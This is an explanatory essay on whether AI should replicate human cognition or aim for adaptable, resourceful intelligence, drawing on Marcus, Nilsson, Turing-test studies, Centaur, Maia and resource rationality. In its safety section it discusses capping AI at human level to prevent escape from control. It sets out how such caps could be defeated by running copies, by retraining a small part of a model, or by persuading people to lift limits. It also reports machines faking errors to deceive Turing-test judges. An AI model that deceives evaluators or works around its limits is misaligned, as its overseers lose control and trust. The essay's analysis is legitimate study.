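# Adaptive, Resourceful Intelligence as a Goal for AI, and the Alternative of Copying Human Cognition

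## Two aims: copying human thinking or learning new tasks

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long taken the human mind as a model, but they disagree about what to copy. Some want to build a machine that thinks as people do, errors and limits included. Others want only what makes a person useful in an unfamiliar situation, namely adaptability and resourcefulness. Adaptability is the ability to become competent at a new task quickly, with little experience and little help, as when a cook who has never seen an induction hob works it out in a minute. Resourcefulness is the ability to reach a goal by other means when the expected tools, information or steps are missing, as when a cook who can't find the rolling pin uses a wine bottle.

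The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote *Kluge*, a book about the mind's flaws, argues that AI should not try to "replicate the human mind in every detail", because the world already has 8 billion human minds and many of them are "pretty problematic". The human limits he lists include shaky memory, weak self-control and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. He wants machines to compensate for human weaknesses, as calculators and databases do. But he also thinks people are well ahead of machines in some ways, including cognitive flexibility and long-term planning in unusual situations.

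Marcus had written a book on human error, so he expected someone to call him inconsistent for thinking people smarter than machines. He answers that intelligence has many dimensions, and that people lead on some and machines on others. His claim that machines lag in flexibility is about the machines of a particular moment, when language models were still "lousy" at decimal arithmetic. (A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions or write code.) That claim could go out of date without affecting his claim that machines should not copy human limits, which is about goals.

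AI researchers can learn from the human mind without trying to copy it. Marcus and Davis (2021) wrote in *Insights for AI from the Human Mind* that machines "need not replicate the human mind", but that a thorough understanding of it may bring major advances. Their example of what was missing is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Its makers would have to retrain it from scratch to play on a rectangular board instead of a square one, while a human champion would presumably adapt.

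### Three aims that look alike

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from a third aim, matching what people can do, which resembles both of the others. In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, Laird, Wray and colleagues distinguished it from replication by asking how a researcher would check for success. Cognitive modellers build programs to understand human thought, so they compare a program's reaction times and error rates with people's, and a program that never makes mistakes is a bad model. Researchers who want human-level capability don't need that comparison. Their goal is the full range of human cognitive abilities, and Laird, Wray and colleagues call imitating people "a tactic instead of a necessity" for reaching it.

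Laird and colleagues use "taskability" for how far a system can take on and start a new task, and "instructability" for how well it can accept knowledge and skills from others. People can take on new tasks and learn from others without a programmer who understands their internal workings, but Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could not. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) says engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson and have people score new data to move it into insurance or call-centre work. It compares this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

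A machine can meet one of these aims and miss the others. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than people do, but it neither thinks like a person nor learns anything. Adding more narrow skills does not solve this problem. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, imagines a "Kludge AI" that bundles the best narrow programs of the day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and mediocre or terrible at the rest. Most people's abilities are also uneven, but the Kludge AI would not necessarily be able to apply what it learned in one domain to another.

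People probably confuse the two aims because humans who can do a task can usually learn new ones too. Someone who passes the bar exam, for example, can usually read up on an unfamiliar area of law, so a passing score is also evidence of an ability to learn. The computer scientist Ernest Davis has pointed out that people who design tests for humans assume the test takers share the basic features of human intelligence. An AI may not share them. The same worry applies to any benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare systems. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that exams such as the bar cannot distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. A high score is therefore decent evidence that a machine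 can do the tasks on the test, but much weaker evidence that it could learn new ones.

### A newcomer in the kitchen

In 2007 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told *PC World* that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house. AI researchers turned his claim into a test, and Adams and colleagues wrote out the procedure. The householder has agreed to take part but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot knocks, explains itself, comes in when invited, finds the kitchen and the coffee things, makes the coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

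Suppose three robots come to the door, one for each aim.

The robot that replicates human cognition makes coffee as a human guest would. It opens the wrong cupboards, forgets which ones it has already tried, and perhaps turns the dial the wrong way because the last machine it used worked in reverse. Its makers would count these mistakes in its favor if human guests made them about as often. The robot that matches human performance only has to produce the coffee, and its makers may have loaded it with the manual of every coffee machine ever sold. The robot that learns tries a paper towel if the filters have run out. The important measures for this robot are how much help it needs before it can work the machine and how well it handles a different task, such as laundry, the next day.

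Two terms help describe how the last two robots differ. A prior is knowledge or an assumption that a system has before it starts a task, and the stack of manuals is a very large prior. Generalization is performing well on cases that differ from those the system learned from, such as a new kitchen after practice in thirty others. A robot with a large enough prior can make coffee in an unfamiliar house while generalizing very little.

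Adams and colleagues thought this loophole was mostly closed. They conceded that a team could build in a database of coffee machines, but not the exact movements for each one, because counters, jars and dispensers vary so much. They judged that the only reasonably economical route was a robot able to learn "any similar domestic chore". They compared this with a ten-year-old, who could cope in the vast majority of homes after about a week of demonstrations and practice in different ones.

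Past predictions of this kind give some reason for doubt. MIRI suggests that an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have taken a self-driving car as proof of general intelligence. Google then built one using what the essay calls "cheats", including precise maps of almost every road and parking lot in the country. Similarly, researchers in 1958 hoped that a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect, but the machines that eventually won could do little besides play chess. So we can't treat a machine's ability to make coffee as evidence of learning unless we also know what its makers built in beforehand.

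Wozniak himself held that a robot can't be programmed for this task and has to learn it by watching how people make coffee. The personal site Charcoal Design calls that a leap, because people can program any skill they understand well enough to spell out. This seems right about coffee, but the robot's makers have then done the learning for it and will have to do it again for the next chore.

Robots had begun to manage parts of the errand by late 2026. In April the company Physical Intelligence showed a model, π0.7, that partly completed the task of cooking sweet potatoes in an air fryer, though its training data contained no such scenario, as reported in ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with Untrained Skills*. In September Adcock (2026), the chief executive of the robot maker Figure, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that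 its robot was doing tasks there without any new training. Working in an unseen house is central to Wozniak's challenge, although the full test also requires the robot to talk with the householder at the door and handle their coffee preferences.

Other teams skip the specialised robot model and have a general-purpose model control the robot. The model works as an agent, choosing an action in pursuit of a goal, observing the result and choosing again. It needs a harness, the software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and stores its notes. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues gave five of Anthropic's Claude models control of a simulated robot in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the same situations were described in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the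 robot. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The team designed the situations to bring out failures, so a household should not expect that rate. The result is still a clear failure of generalisation, because the models' good behaviour in the written situations did not carry over to controlling the robot.

### Resourcefulness, reliability and jobs

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. Marcus defines it as intelligence that is general and flexible, with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He writes in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that two of the people who brought the term into use, Ben Goertzel and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, accepted his definition at the time. The definition requires a machine to perform at least about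 as well as people do, but not to work the way human minds do.

In 2023 Legg described AGI differently, as performing better than a typical person on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus objected that this lowered the bar. People are bad at long multiplication, he wrote, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person, because a calculator has to be right every time. He also distrusted the benchmarks behind such comparisons, since the answers may have been in a system's training data. In his view, "the ability to cope with new things" is what makes an intelligence general.

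These are good objections, but they concern different qualities. The calculator argument is about reliability, which a calculator has with almost no resourcefulness. Coping with new things takes adaptability and resourcefulness, and a system with those qualities might still do a job well one day and fail at it the next. Marcus reasonably wants both reliability and resourcefulness, but his definition is looser than his argument. A machine exactly as reliable as a person would satisfy "comparable to", yet would make far too many mistakes to be used as a calculator. The definition also doesn't include a way to measure either quality.

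In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress is the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints his sample of jobs, which runs from dishwasher and roofer's helper to paralegal and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and asked what they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all of these jobs. He later relaxed the test so that machines need only be capable of taking over the jobs, whether or not any employer lets them.

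Nilsson's test measures whether systems can match human performance. A company could in principle pass it with thousands of separate programs, one per job, but Nilsson did not want that approach. In the same article, as Adams and colleagues quote it, he argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that start with minimal, though extensive, built-in abilities and can learn or be taught any of the thousands of jobs that people perform. His method therefore fits the aim of learning new tasks.

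MIRI's essay illustrates why the method matters by imagining a vocational exam for every important job. Probably no one could pass them all, but many unusually able people could perhaps pass nearly any one of them after a lifetime of training in that skill. On this view, human breadth lies mostly in what people could learn rather than in what any one person can do today.

### A map of the definitions

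*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, sorts the many definitions in circulation along two axes. One axis runs from systems that can already do tasks to systems that can learn to do them. The other concerns which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The paper's table places five proposals on these axes by their wording. They include proposals from Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, from DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as well as the paper's own goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI).

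| Proposal | Doing or learning | Which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Doing | Anything computable |
| Hassabis: do pretty much any cognitive task humans can | Doing | Anything humans can do, if cognitive |
| OpenAI's charter: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Doing | Important human tasks |
| Nilsson: educable systems that can learn people's jobs | Learning | Important human tasks |
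| SAI: learn to exceed humans at their tasks, and learn useful tasks they cannot do | Learning | Human tasks, plus useful tasks beyond them |

Goldfeder and colleagues prefer the learning end of the first axis because evaluators can measure how fast a system learns a new task, whereas a definition based on what a system can do requires an ever-growing set of benchmarks. On the second axis, they object to considering only human tasks. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but ordinary chess software beats him easily, and they consider him good at chess only by human standards, which they think are low.

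Neither axis of the map measures how a system thinks, so copying human thinking has no separate position on it. The paper criticises definitions that amount to "mimicking humans" as far too limited a goal. But one of those definitions asks for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a level of performance that a machine could reach even if it worked nothing like a human mind. The criticism holds against copying how people think, but it shows only that matching their performance may be too low a target.

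Hassabis, with Elon Musk's agreement, has objected to the claim that human intelligence is narrow. He thinks it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. He argues that brains are general because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time, memory or data, and that under real constraints people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides disagree about whether to take a learner's limits into account when judging it. Both are impressed by people's capacity to learn, and neither bases its argument on the tasks people can already do.

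## Why people build human limits into machines

Marcus lists unreliable memory and weak self-control among the human flaws that machines needn't share, but engineers have deliberately built similar flaws into machines for decades. They do it to pass a machine off as a person, to study people, to teach and work with them, or to keep a machine weak enough to control. These purposes have little in common, and a good argument for one may not support the others.

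### Passing as a person

Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to work out which is the machine. In one sample exchange, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The machine waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721, and the machine's answer is what a person would get by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds.

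Turing considered the objection that a judge could unmask any machine by setting it arithmetic, since its "deadly accuracy" would give it away. He replied that the machine would make deliberate mistakes "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes this passage at the start of its own case for limited machines. Turing's machine only imitates a human limit, since it can do the sums correctly. It also needs a good idea of how people get sums wrong.

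People gave early chatbots human limits to hide the programs' lack of ability. Eugene Goostman, a program that convinced 33% of its judges it was human, posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English, so judges forgave its bad grammar and ignorance. Modern language models have the opposite problem of knowing too much and writing too well.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego tested how far acting could fix that. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program side by side, then decided which was human (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who uses a lot of internet slang, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time; 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. When the prompt said only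 that this was a Turing test, they picked it 36% of the time. In a later run with fifteen-minute chats, judges picked GPT-5, again playing a persona, 59% of the time. Judges tended to read typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person, and in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen attributes the models' success to making mistakes as a human would.

Bergen also thought the models were better at appearing human than at working out what that would take. A Finnish experiment from May 2026 counts against this. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write the instructions for the role. It wrote that the player has no perfect memory, may forget details, and should avoid understanding everything "too quickly and perfectly". In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The sample is too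 small to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine. But the judges' favourite clue clearly misled them, since they took colloquial Finnish as the mark of a person in 23 rounds and were right in only two.

Judges did better in an earlier game that *Who are you?* (2026) cites. Over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and identified their partner correctly 68% of the time, but only 60% when the partner was a bot. Such results depend on the model, the role and what judges expect of machines.

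Bergen now says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence, which seems right. Humanlikeness does have legitimate uses, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy mention video-game enemies that deliberately miss their first shot so the player learns where the attack is coming from. But a machine that has to do a job rather than fool or entertain someone gains little from it.

### Predicting what people do

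Psychologists have a better reason to want a machine to make human errors, because they study those errors. Their models usually cover only one kind of task, such as choosing between gambles. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) set out to build one model that predicts human behaviour in any experiment they could describe in words.

The researchers first assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text. They then took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and added a small set of new parameters (the numbers that training sets), amounting to 0.15% of the total. Training adjusted only these new parameters. It scored the model only on how well it predicted the words that recorded a person's choice, not the instructions, so the model learned to predict what people did.

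The team held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average error score was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised psychological models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, while the specialised models assigned it about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

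Centaur also handled changes to the tasks. Psych-101 includes a task about spaceships hunting for treasure, and Centaur still predicted better than the specialised model when the story was about magic carpets instead. The gap was wider on a gambling task with three options, where Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98 (lower is better). None of the gambling tasks in Centaur's training had three options.

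Binz and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Critics reply that predicting behaviour is not explaining it. A table based on past harbour records, for example, can predict the tides without including the Moon's gravity, their main cause. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions the inference that a model which matches people's behaviour shares the mechanisms behind it. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, writing that "Emulation is not explanation".

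A person in a long experiment forgets what happened thirty rounds ago. Centaur has the whole transcript as input, so if it correctly predicts the resulting mistake, it does so without forgetting anything. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal states predicted participants' brain activity better than Llama's did, and that its uncertainty about a choice correlated with how long people took to make it. But these are correlations too, and a good predictor could produce them while working quite differently from a brain. Centaur is useful for trying out an experiment before recruiting anyone, or for finding what theorists' own models miss, but it is unproven as a copy of human thinking.

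### Partners who err in familiar ways

Chess programs have been far stronger than people for about two decades, which has made them dull opponents and poor teachers. The usual remedy is to weaken a program by limiting how many moves ahead it can search. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) found that this does not make a program play more like a person. They tested 15 weakened versions of Stockfish, the leading program, on real games from the website Lichess. The versions matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and every one they plotted predicted strong players better than weak ones. Even for a fairly weak player, the best predictor was the strongest Stockfish.

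The chess program Maia uses the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero, but it learned from human games rather than by playing against itself. Each of its nine versions was trained on 12 million games between players in one narrow band of skill, to predict the move a player would make rather than the best move. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46% to nearly 53%, and each version did best on players close to its own band. Letting Maia search ahead made its predictions worse.

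Later versions have improved on this. *Maia-2* (2024) covers all skill levels with a single model and predicts mistakes better than the original. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces Maia-3, which matches 57.1% of human moves, and suggests using the model in teaching and tutoring. A tutor who knows which blunder a player of a given level is likely to make can set the position as an exercise before the player loses a game that way.

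Human limits can also make a machine's mistakes easier to predict. Someone who works with a fallible partner has to decide, case by case, when to rely on it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes how users learn when a system is right, and how learning this well improves the team's results. An update that makes the system more accurate overall can therefore still cause trouble if it moves the errors to places where users don't expect them. People already know many of the mistakes to expect from a human-like partner, because they have spent their lives watching other people tire, hurry and overlook things.

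Human-like errors help because they are predictable, but other errors can be predictable too. In an experiment described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers sabotaged an AI that commanded soldiers in a video game. One version stopped attacking whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, which no human commander would do. Participants who understood the rule could still work around it by luring the enemy out of that corner. The paper concludes that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make for a better team than a more capable one that is hard to follow. Making an AI's errors human-like is one way to get that consistency, and it leaves the user less to learn.

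### Capping a machine for safety

Trazzi and Yampolskiy want human limits for a different reason. They argue that a general AI could come to exceed people in nearly everything and escape their control if nobody limits it on purpose. So they propose holding its hardware and software at or below human levels. They would allow it no more than 10 gigabytes of storage, because with more it could store all of Wikipedia. Its working memory would hold two or three items. Artificial delays would slow its perception and decisions, and it would be unable to rewrite its own code. They would also build in selected human biases.

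Trazzi and Yampolskiy's limits on memory and speed apply to each machine separately, so an owner could get around them by running a thousand capped machines together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work Trazzi and Yampolskiy draw on, counts a large enough group of lesser minds as one form of superintelligence. Keeping Wikipedia out of a machine's storage also achieves little if the machine can look things up online. The cap therefore requires cutting the machine off from the network, which would prevent it from doing most of the work people would want from it.

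The push for faster hardware comes more from a machine's owner than from the machine. Trazzi and Yampolskiy estimate that enough disk space to match a human brain cost at most about $50,000 in 2017. A hardware cap therefore lasts only as long as everyone with that much money agrees to keep it. They also admit that operations per second are not a safe measure, because a machine's algorithms may be much more efficient than a brain's.

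It also matters whether a cap removes an ability or only stops the machine from showing it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained simple detectors to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from Maia-2's internal states. The detectors were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed between the novice and expert settings. At the novice setting, Maia-2 still represented threats that its moves ignored. The researchers then retrained only the output layer, which turns internal states into a move and holds 8.2% of the parameters. On positions where the lowest setting tends to blunder, the program then chose the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%.

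They had picked positions that the expert setting already got right, so the retraining recovered an existing skill rather than creating one. This illustrates the worry that anyone who can retrain a small part of a model can remove a cap that limits only its behaviour. A machine with too little storage to hold the knowledge would not have this weakness, but it would also lack the knowledge for good purposes. A 10-gigabyte limit would rule out Llama 3.1 70B, the model Centaur is built on, which takes up about 35 gigabytes even in the compressed form that Binz and colleagues used.

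The biases are the most doubtful part of the plan. Trazzi and Yampolskiy hope that the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long things take, would stop a machine from successfully planning a takeover, but it might equally make the machine overconfident enough to try. They expect confirmation bias to strengthen the machine's belief that it should help people, but the same bias would protect a bad belief if the machine started with one. They also recommend functional fixedness, the tendency to see only the usual use of an object, so that the machine won't "hack" anything. This proposed safety measure simply removes resourcefulness. A cook with that bias, for example, would never think of rolling out dough with a wine bottle.

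Trazzi and Yampolskiy also assume that a machine with human-level intelligence couldn't talk people into lifting its limits, although human con artists manage comparable things all the time. They acknowledge serious weaknesses in their design. It supposes that the first general AI will imitate the brain with neural networks, a machine under such heavy constraints may not be able to think generally at all, and the plan doesn't show how to make a more capable system safe. A cap might still be sensible for a sealed experimental system from which nobody needs much work. For a machine meant to do regular work, it gives up a lot of usefulness in return for a barrier that copying, tools or a little retraining could defeat.

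### Habits picked up from text

In all these cases somebody chose to imitate people. Language models also pick up human habits that nobody chose, because they learn from what people have written. Developers who imitate people deliberately have a target and a way to check whether they hit it. Maia's developers, for example, can set a skill level and count how many of its moves match those of human players. Inherited habits have no such target or check, and a company may release a model without knowing it has them.

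In chess, a general-purpose language model predicted human moves about as well as a program built to imitate players. Monroe and colleagues compared several programs on 884,049 positions from human games. Maia-2, the dedicated imitator, matched 52.0% of the players' moves, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 matched 53.7%, though GPT-3.5 had the advantage of seeing the earlier moves of each game and Maia-2 did not. Centaur's results show a similar pattern in psychology experiments. Before any training on those experiments, Llama had an error score of 0.58, close to the 0.56 of models that psychologists had designed for the same tasks.

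Neither figure separates mistakes from other human behaviour. A program can match a human move because the move is good, and it can predict a biased choice without being prone to make one itself. The figures therefore measure how much human behaviour a model has absorbed, but they don't give the rate of any particular bias. They do show that keeping human quirks out of a language model takes work. Dietrich and colleagues, who would like AI to correct human bias, concede that current systems sometimes reinforce it.

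### Objections to copying people

Dietrich and colleagues object to building a machine with a human-like mind, mainly on moral grounds. They consider the reasons people give for wanting one: company in the universe, the challenge, scientific insight, and labour that is too dangerous or costly for humans. A machine with a human-like psychology could suffer and would probably fear death, so its makers would be taking risks with somebody else's life. They say that building one for the challenge is like having a baby out of boredom, and that building one to work is building a slave.

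The moral argument depends on whether such a machine could be conscious. Dietrich and colleagues don't claim to know. They reject both the view that machines must be conscious and the view that they can't be, and hold that the possibility alone is a reason for care. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom they cite as an opponent, assumes that AIs will not be conscious, and the argument fails for anyone who shares that assumption. For everyone else, it applies only to machines that reproduce much of human psychology, including motives and stress. It is a weak objection to Maia, which copies human chess moves.

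Their practical argument, which is broader and close to Marcus's, is that "humans are not in short supply" and a different kind of mind can cover for their weaknesses. An aircraft autopilot is valuable because its attention doesn't wander. They want AI research to aim at the best combination of people and machines, and they think machines can help with human biases to the extent that they don't share them. The one way they do want machines to be like people is as team players that can tell when a problem is beyond them, ask for help, and understand what their colleagues can and can't do. That last requirement leaves a place for work like Maia and Centaur, because a good colleague needs a model of human limits but doesn't need to have those limits itself.

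In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson distinguishes machines that replace human labour from machines that let people do new things. His objection to the first kind is that workers whom a machine can replace lose their bargaining power, and with it their say in politics. The owners of the machines might share the proceeds, but nobody could make them. He calls being stuck in that position the Turing trap, and thinks that engineers, businesses and governments all have too much incentive to favour the machines that lead to it.

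He adds that imitation is a poor way to create wealth. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the day, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick, people would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but their health and living standards would have been far below today's. Most of the value created since then lies in goods and services that they didn't have.

This is a strong argument against choosing human jobs as the target, but a weaker one against copying human minds. A machine could put a bookkeeper out of work without thinking like one, and would do so faster if it never made a bookkeeper's mistakes. Adaptability doesn't avoid the trap either, because a machine that learns new tasks quickly can also take the jobs workers move to next. Brynjolfsson does see an attraction in human-like intelligence. He writes that specialised technologies fail when something unexpected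 happens, and "that is where human-like intelligence excels". He does not say whether people handle the unexpected well because of their mental limits or in spite of them.

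## Whether mental limits make people adaptable

A being with perfect memory and unlimited time to think would have little need to learn quickly, break problems into steps or ask for advice. People do all of these things, perhaps because their limits force them to. The best argument against leaving human limits out of a machine is that these limits may produce adaptability, so a machine without them might never acquire it.

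### Little time, one brain and no copying

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces many features of human intelligence to limits on people's time, computation and communication. Communication is limited because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

People have limited time, so they must learn from little data. They could not have survived if they needed thousands of examples to learn to recognise a tiger, and a whole lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience. They therefore need good inductive biases, which are all the influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. People who build machines can often get more data instead. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of non-stop speech.

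Griffiths illustrates limited computation with the Rubik's cube. Computers can solve it from any position in at most 20 moves, using a huge table of stored solutions. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their method fits in a short booklet. They set subgoals, such as finishing one side, and reuse sequences of moves they have memorised. Griffiths thinks subgoals are a consequence of limited computation rather than a necessary part of intelligence, because a system with enough computing power could plan all the way to the end. But he thinks reusing parts of old solutions helps people cope with a wide range of tasks.

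People developed language, writing and teaching because their ability to communicate is limited, and these let them build on what others have learned. Machines can skip all this by copying data directly.

This explains well why people need shortcuts, but not why their shortcuts are so flexible. Griffiths notes that other animals face the same three limits, and most of them are much less adaptable than people. Newborn gazelles are short of time too, but they evolved a built-in ability to run soon after birth instead of having to learn it. So the limits can't be enough to produce adaptability, even if they helped produce it in people.

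Engineers can also impose a limit during training without building it into the finished system. In metalearning, or learning to learn, a system practises on many tasks with only a little data for each. An inner loop learns each task, and an outer loop adjusts the system's starting point so that the inner loop learns faster next time. Griffiths compares the inner loop to an individual's learning and the outer loop to evolution. The finished system could still have a perfect memory and a fast processor, because its makers restricted only the data for each practice task.

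### The price of thinking

Griffiths describes a paradox about human nature. Psychologists see people as error-prone decision-makers, while computer scientists admire how efficiently they solve so many different problems. He attributes both to limited computing power, which forces people to use rough methods but also to use them well. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) call this approach resource rationality. On this view, the best mental strategy is the one that maximises expected reward minus the cost of thinking. In symbols, a person should choose the computation *c* that gives the highest value of

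max over *a* of E*c*[*u*(*x*) | *a*] − cost(*c*)

Here *a* is an action, *x* is its outcome, and *u*(*x*) is how good that outcome is. E*c* is the average the person expects after doing the computation. The first part is the expected reward of the action that looks best after some thought. The second part, which the classical theory of rational choice leaves out, accounts for the resources that thinking uses.

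In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) use this idea to explain why people seem to think so little before deciding. Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. She imagines one possible state of the traffic, with more likely states coming to mind more often, and notes which route would be faster. Each state she imagines is a sample, and she takes the route that is faster in most of her samples.

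If the likelier route is faster with probability *p*, and most of her samples favour that route with probability *q*, she chooses correctly with probability *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). With a single sample, *q* equals *p*. If *p* is 0.7, she is right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who knows the exact odds.

More samples would improve her accuracy, but they take time. Suppose she faces a long series of such choices. Each choice takes five seconds to carry out, plus one second per sample, and earns $1 if correct. The table shows the expected results over ten minutes if every value of *p* from 0.5 to 1 is equally common.

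| Samples per choice | Choices made | Share correct | Earnings if errors are free | Earnings if each error costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 50% | $60 | $0 |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | $67 | $33 |
| 3 | 75 | 70% | $53 | $30 |
| 15 | 30 | 74% | $22 | $14 |

Taking one sample per choice earns the most under either payment rule. Taking fifteen improves each choice but leaves time for only 30 choices. Vul and colleagues find that when an error loses as much as a correct choice earns, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as taking a sample.

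When researchers asked people to estimate the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes, the median answer was close to the ideal estimate. But individual answers varied widely, as if each person had thought of only a few cakes.

The best number of samples, however, depends on how long it takes to draw a sample and carry out a choice, and on how much an error costs. If each choice in the example took 100 seconds to carry out, and errors cost $1, nine samples would be best. A machine that could draw a sample in a thousandth of a second should take many more than a person would, even with five-second choices. The example also assumes a long run of small choices, in which a few mistakes hardly matter, so it does not justify thinking only briefly about a single irreversible decision.

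### Intelligence as working with too little

The computer scientist Pei Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as a general-purpose ability to adapt to the environment "when working with insufficient knowledge and resources". He requires an intelligent system to have finite capacity, so it can't store or compute everything. It must also work in real time, be open to new tasks at any moment, and learn from its own experience.

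Wang argues that nobody needs to adapt when they know the best method and have the resources to use it. Ordinary computer programs can handle these problems, and will usually give better answers than an intelligent system would. Intelligence is for the remaining problems, where the best available answer is only good enough. Faster hardware will move some problems out of this group, but he expects there will always be others.

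Like Goldfeder and colleagues, Wang therefore judges a system by how much it can learn to do, and how fast, rather than by what it can already do. But he does not require the system to have human limits. He considers faithfully copying human cognition one possible route to AI, but "still far from justified" as the best one.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with much of a later version of this definition but think it leaves out two kinds of intelligent system. They call one the Resilient Expert, such as a bee that finds its way using landmarks, the sun's position, polarised light and a running record of its own movement, and so rarely lacks what it needs. They call the other the Fragile Genius, such as a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe himself. Neither copes especially well with shortage, yet both seem intelligent.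 Crosby and Shevlin would therefore give more weight to success at complex tasks.

Their examples are convincing about the meaning of the word "intelligence", but they matter less for adaptability. The bee's methods are all for navigation and would not help it with an unrelated task. Wang's emphasis on missing knowledge seems right for choosing a robot to work in an unfamiliar kitchen. But any measure of adaptability has to include some success at tasks, because a robot that constantly learns but never manages to make coffee is not useful to the householder.

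Crosby and Shevlin also count most modern people as Fragile Geniuses, because they would struggle to find food or build shelter without their culture and technology. If so, much of what looks like individual resourcefulness depends on tools and knowledge from other people. A machine could use the same tools and knowledge without sharing the limits that led people to create them.

### Starting small

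Researchers can test more directly whether limits help by giving them to a machine. In 1993, Jeffrey Elman trained a neural network on the grammar of a simple artificial language. With extensive memory, the network failed to learn basic rules. Elman then cleared its memory every few words and gradually lengthened the interval during training. The review *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* reports that the network with restricted memory eventually learned more than the unrestricted one had. This fitted the "less is more" hypothesis, which holds that children learn grammar well partly because they can keep little in mind. But Rohde and Plaut (1999) did not find the advantage Elman reported.

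Researchers have recently returned to the question using transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. An ordinary transformer can use any earlier word in its input, so it lacks human-like forgetting unless someone adds it.

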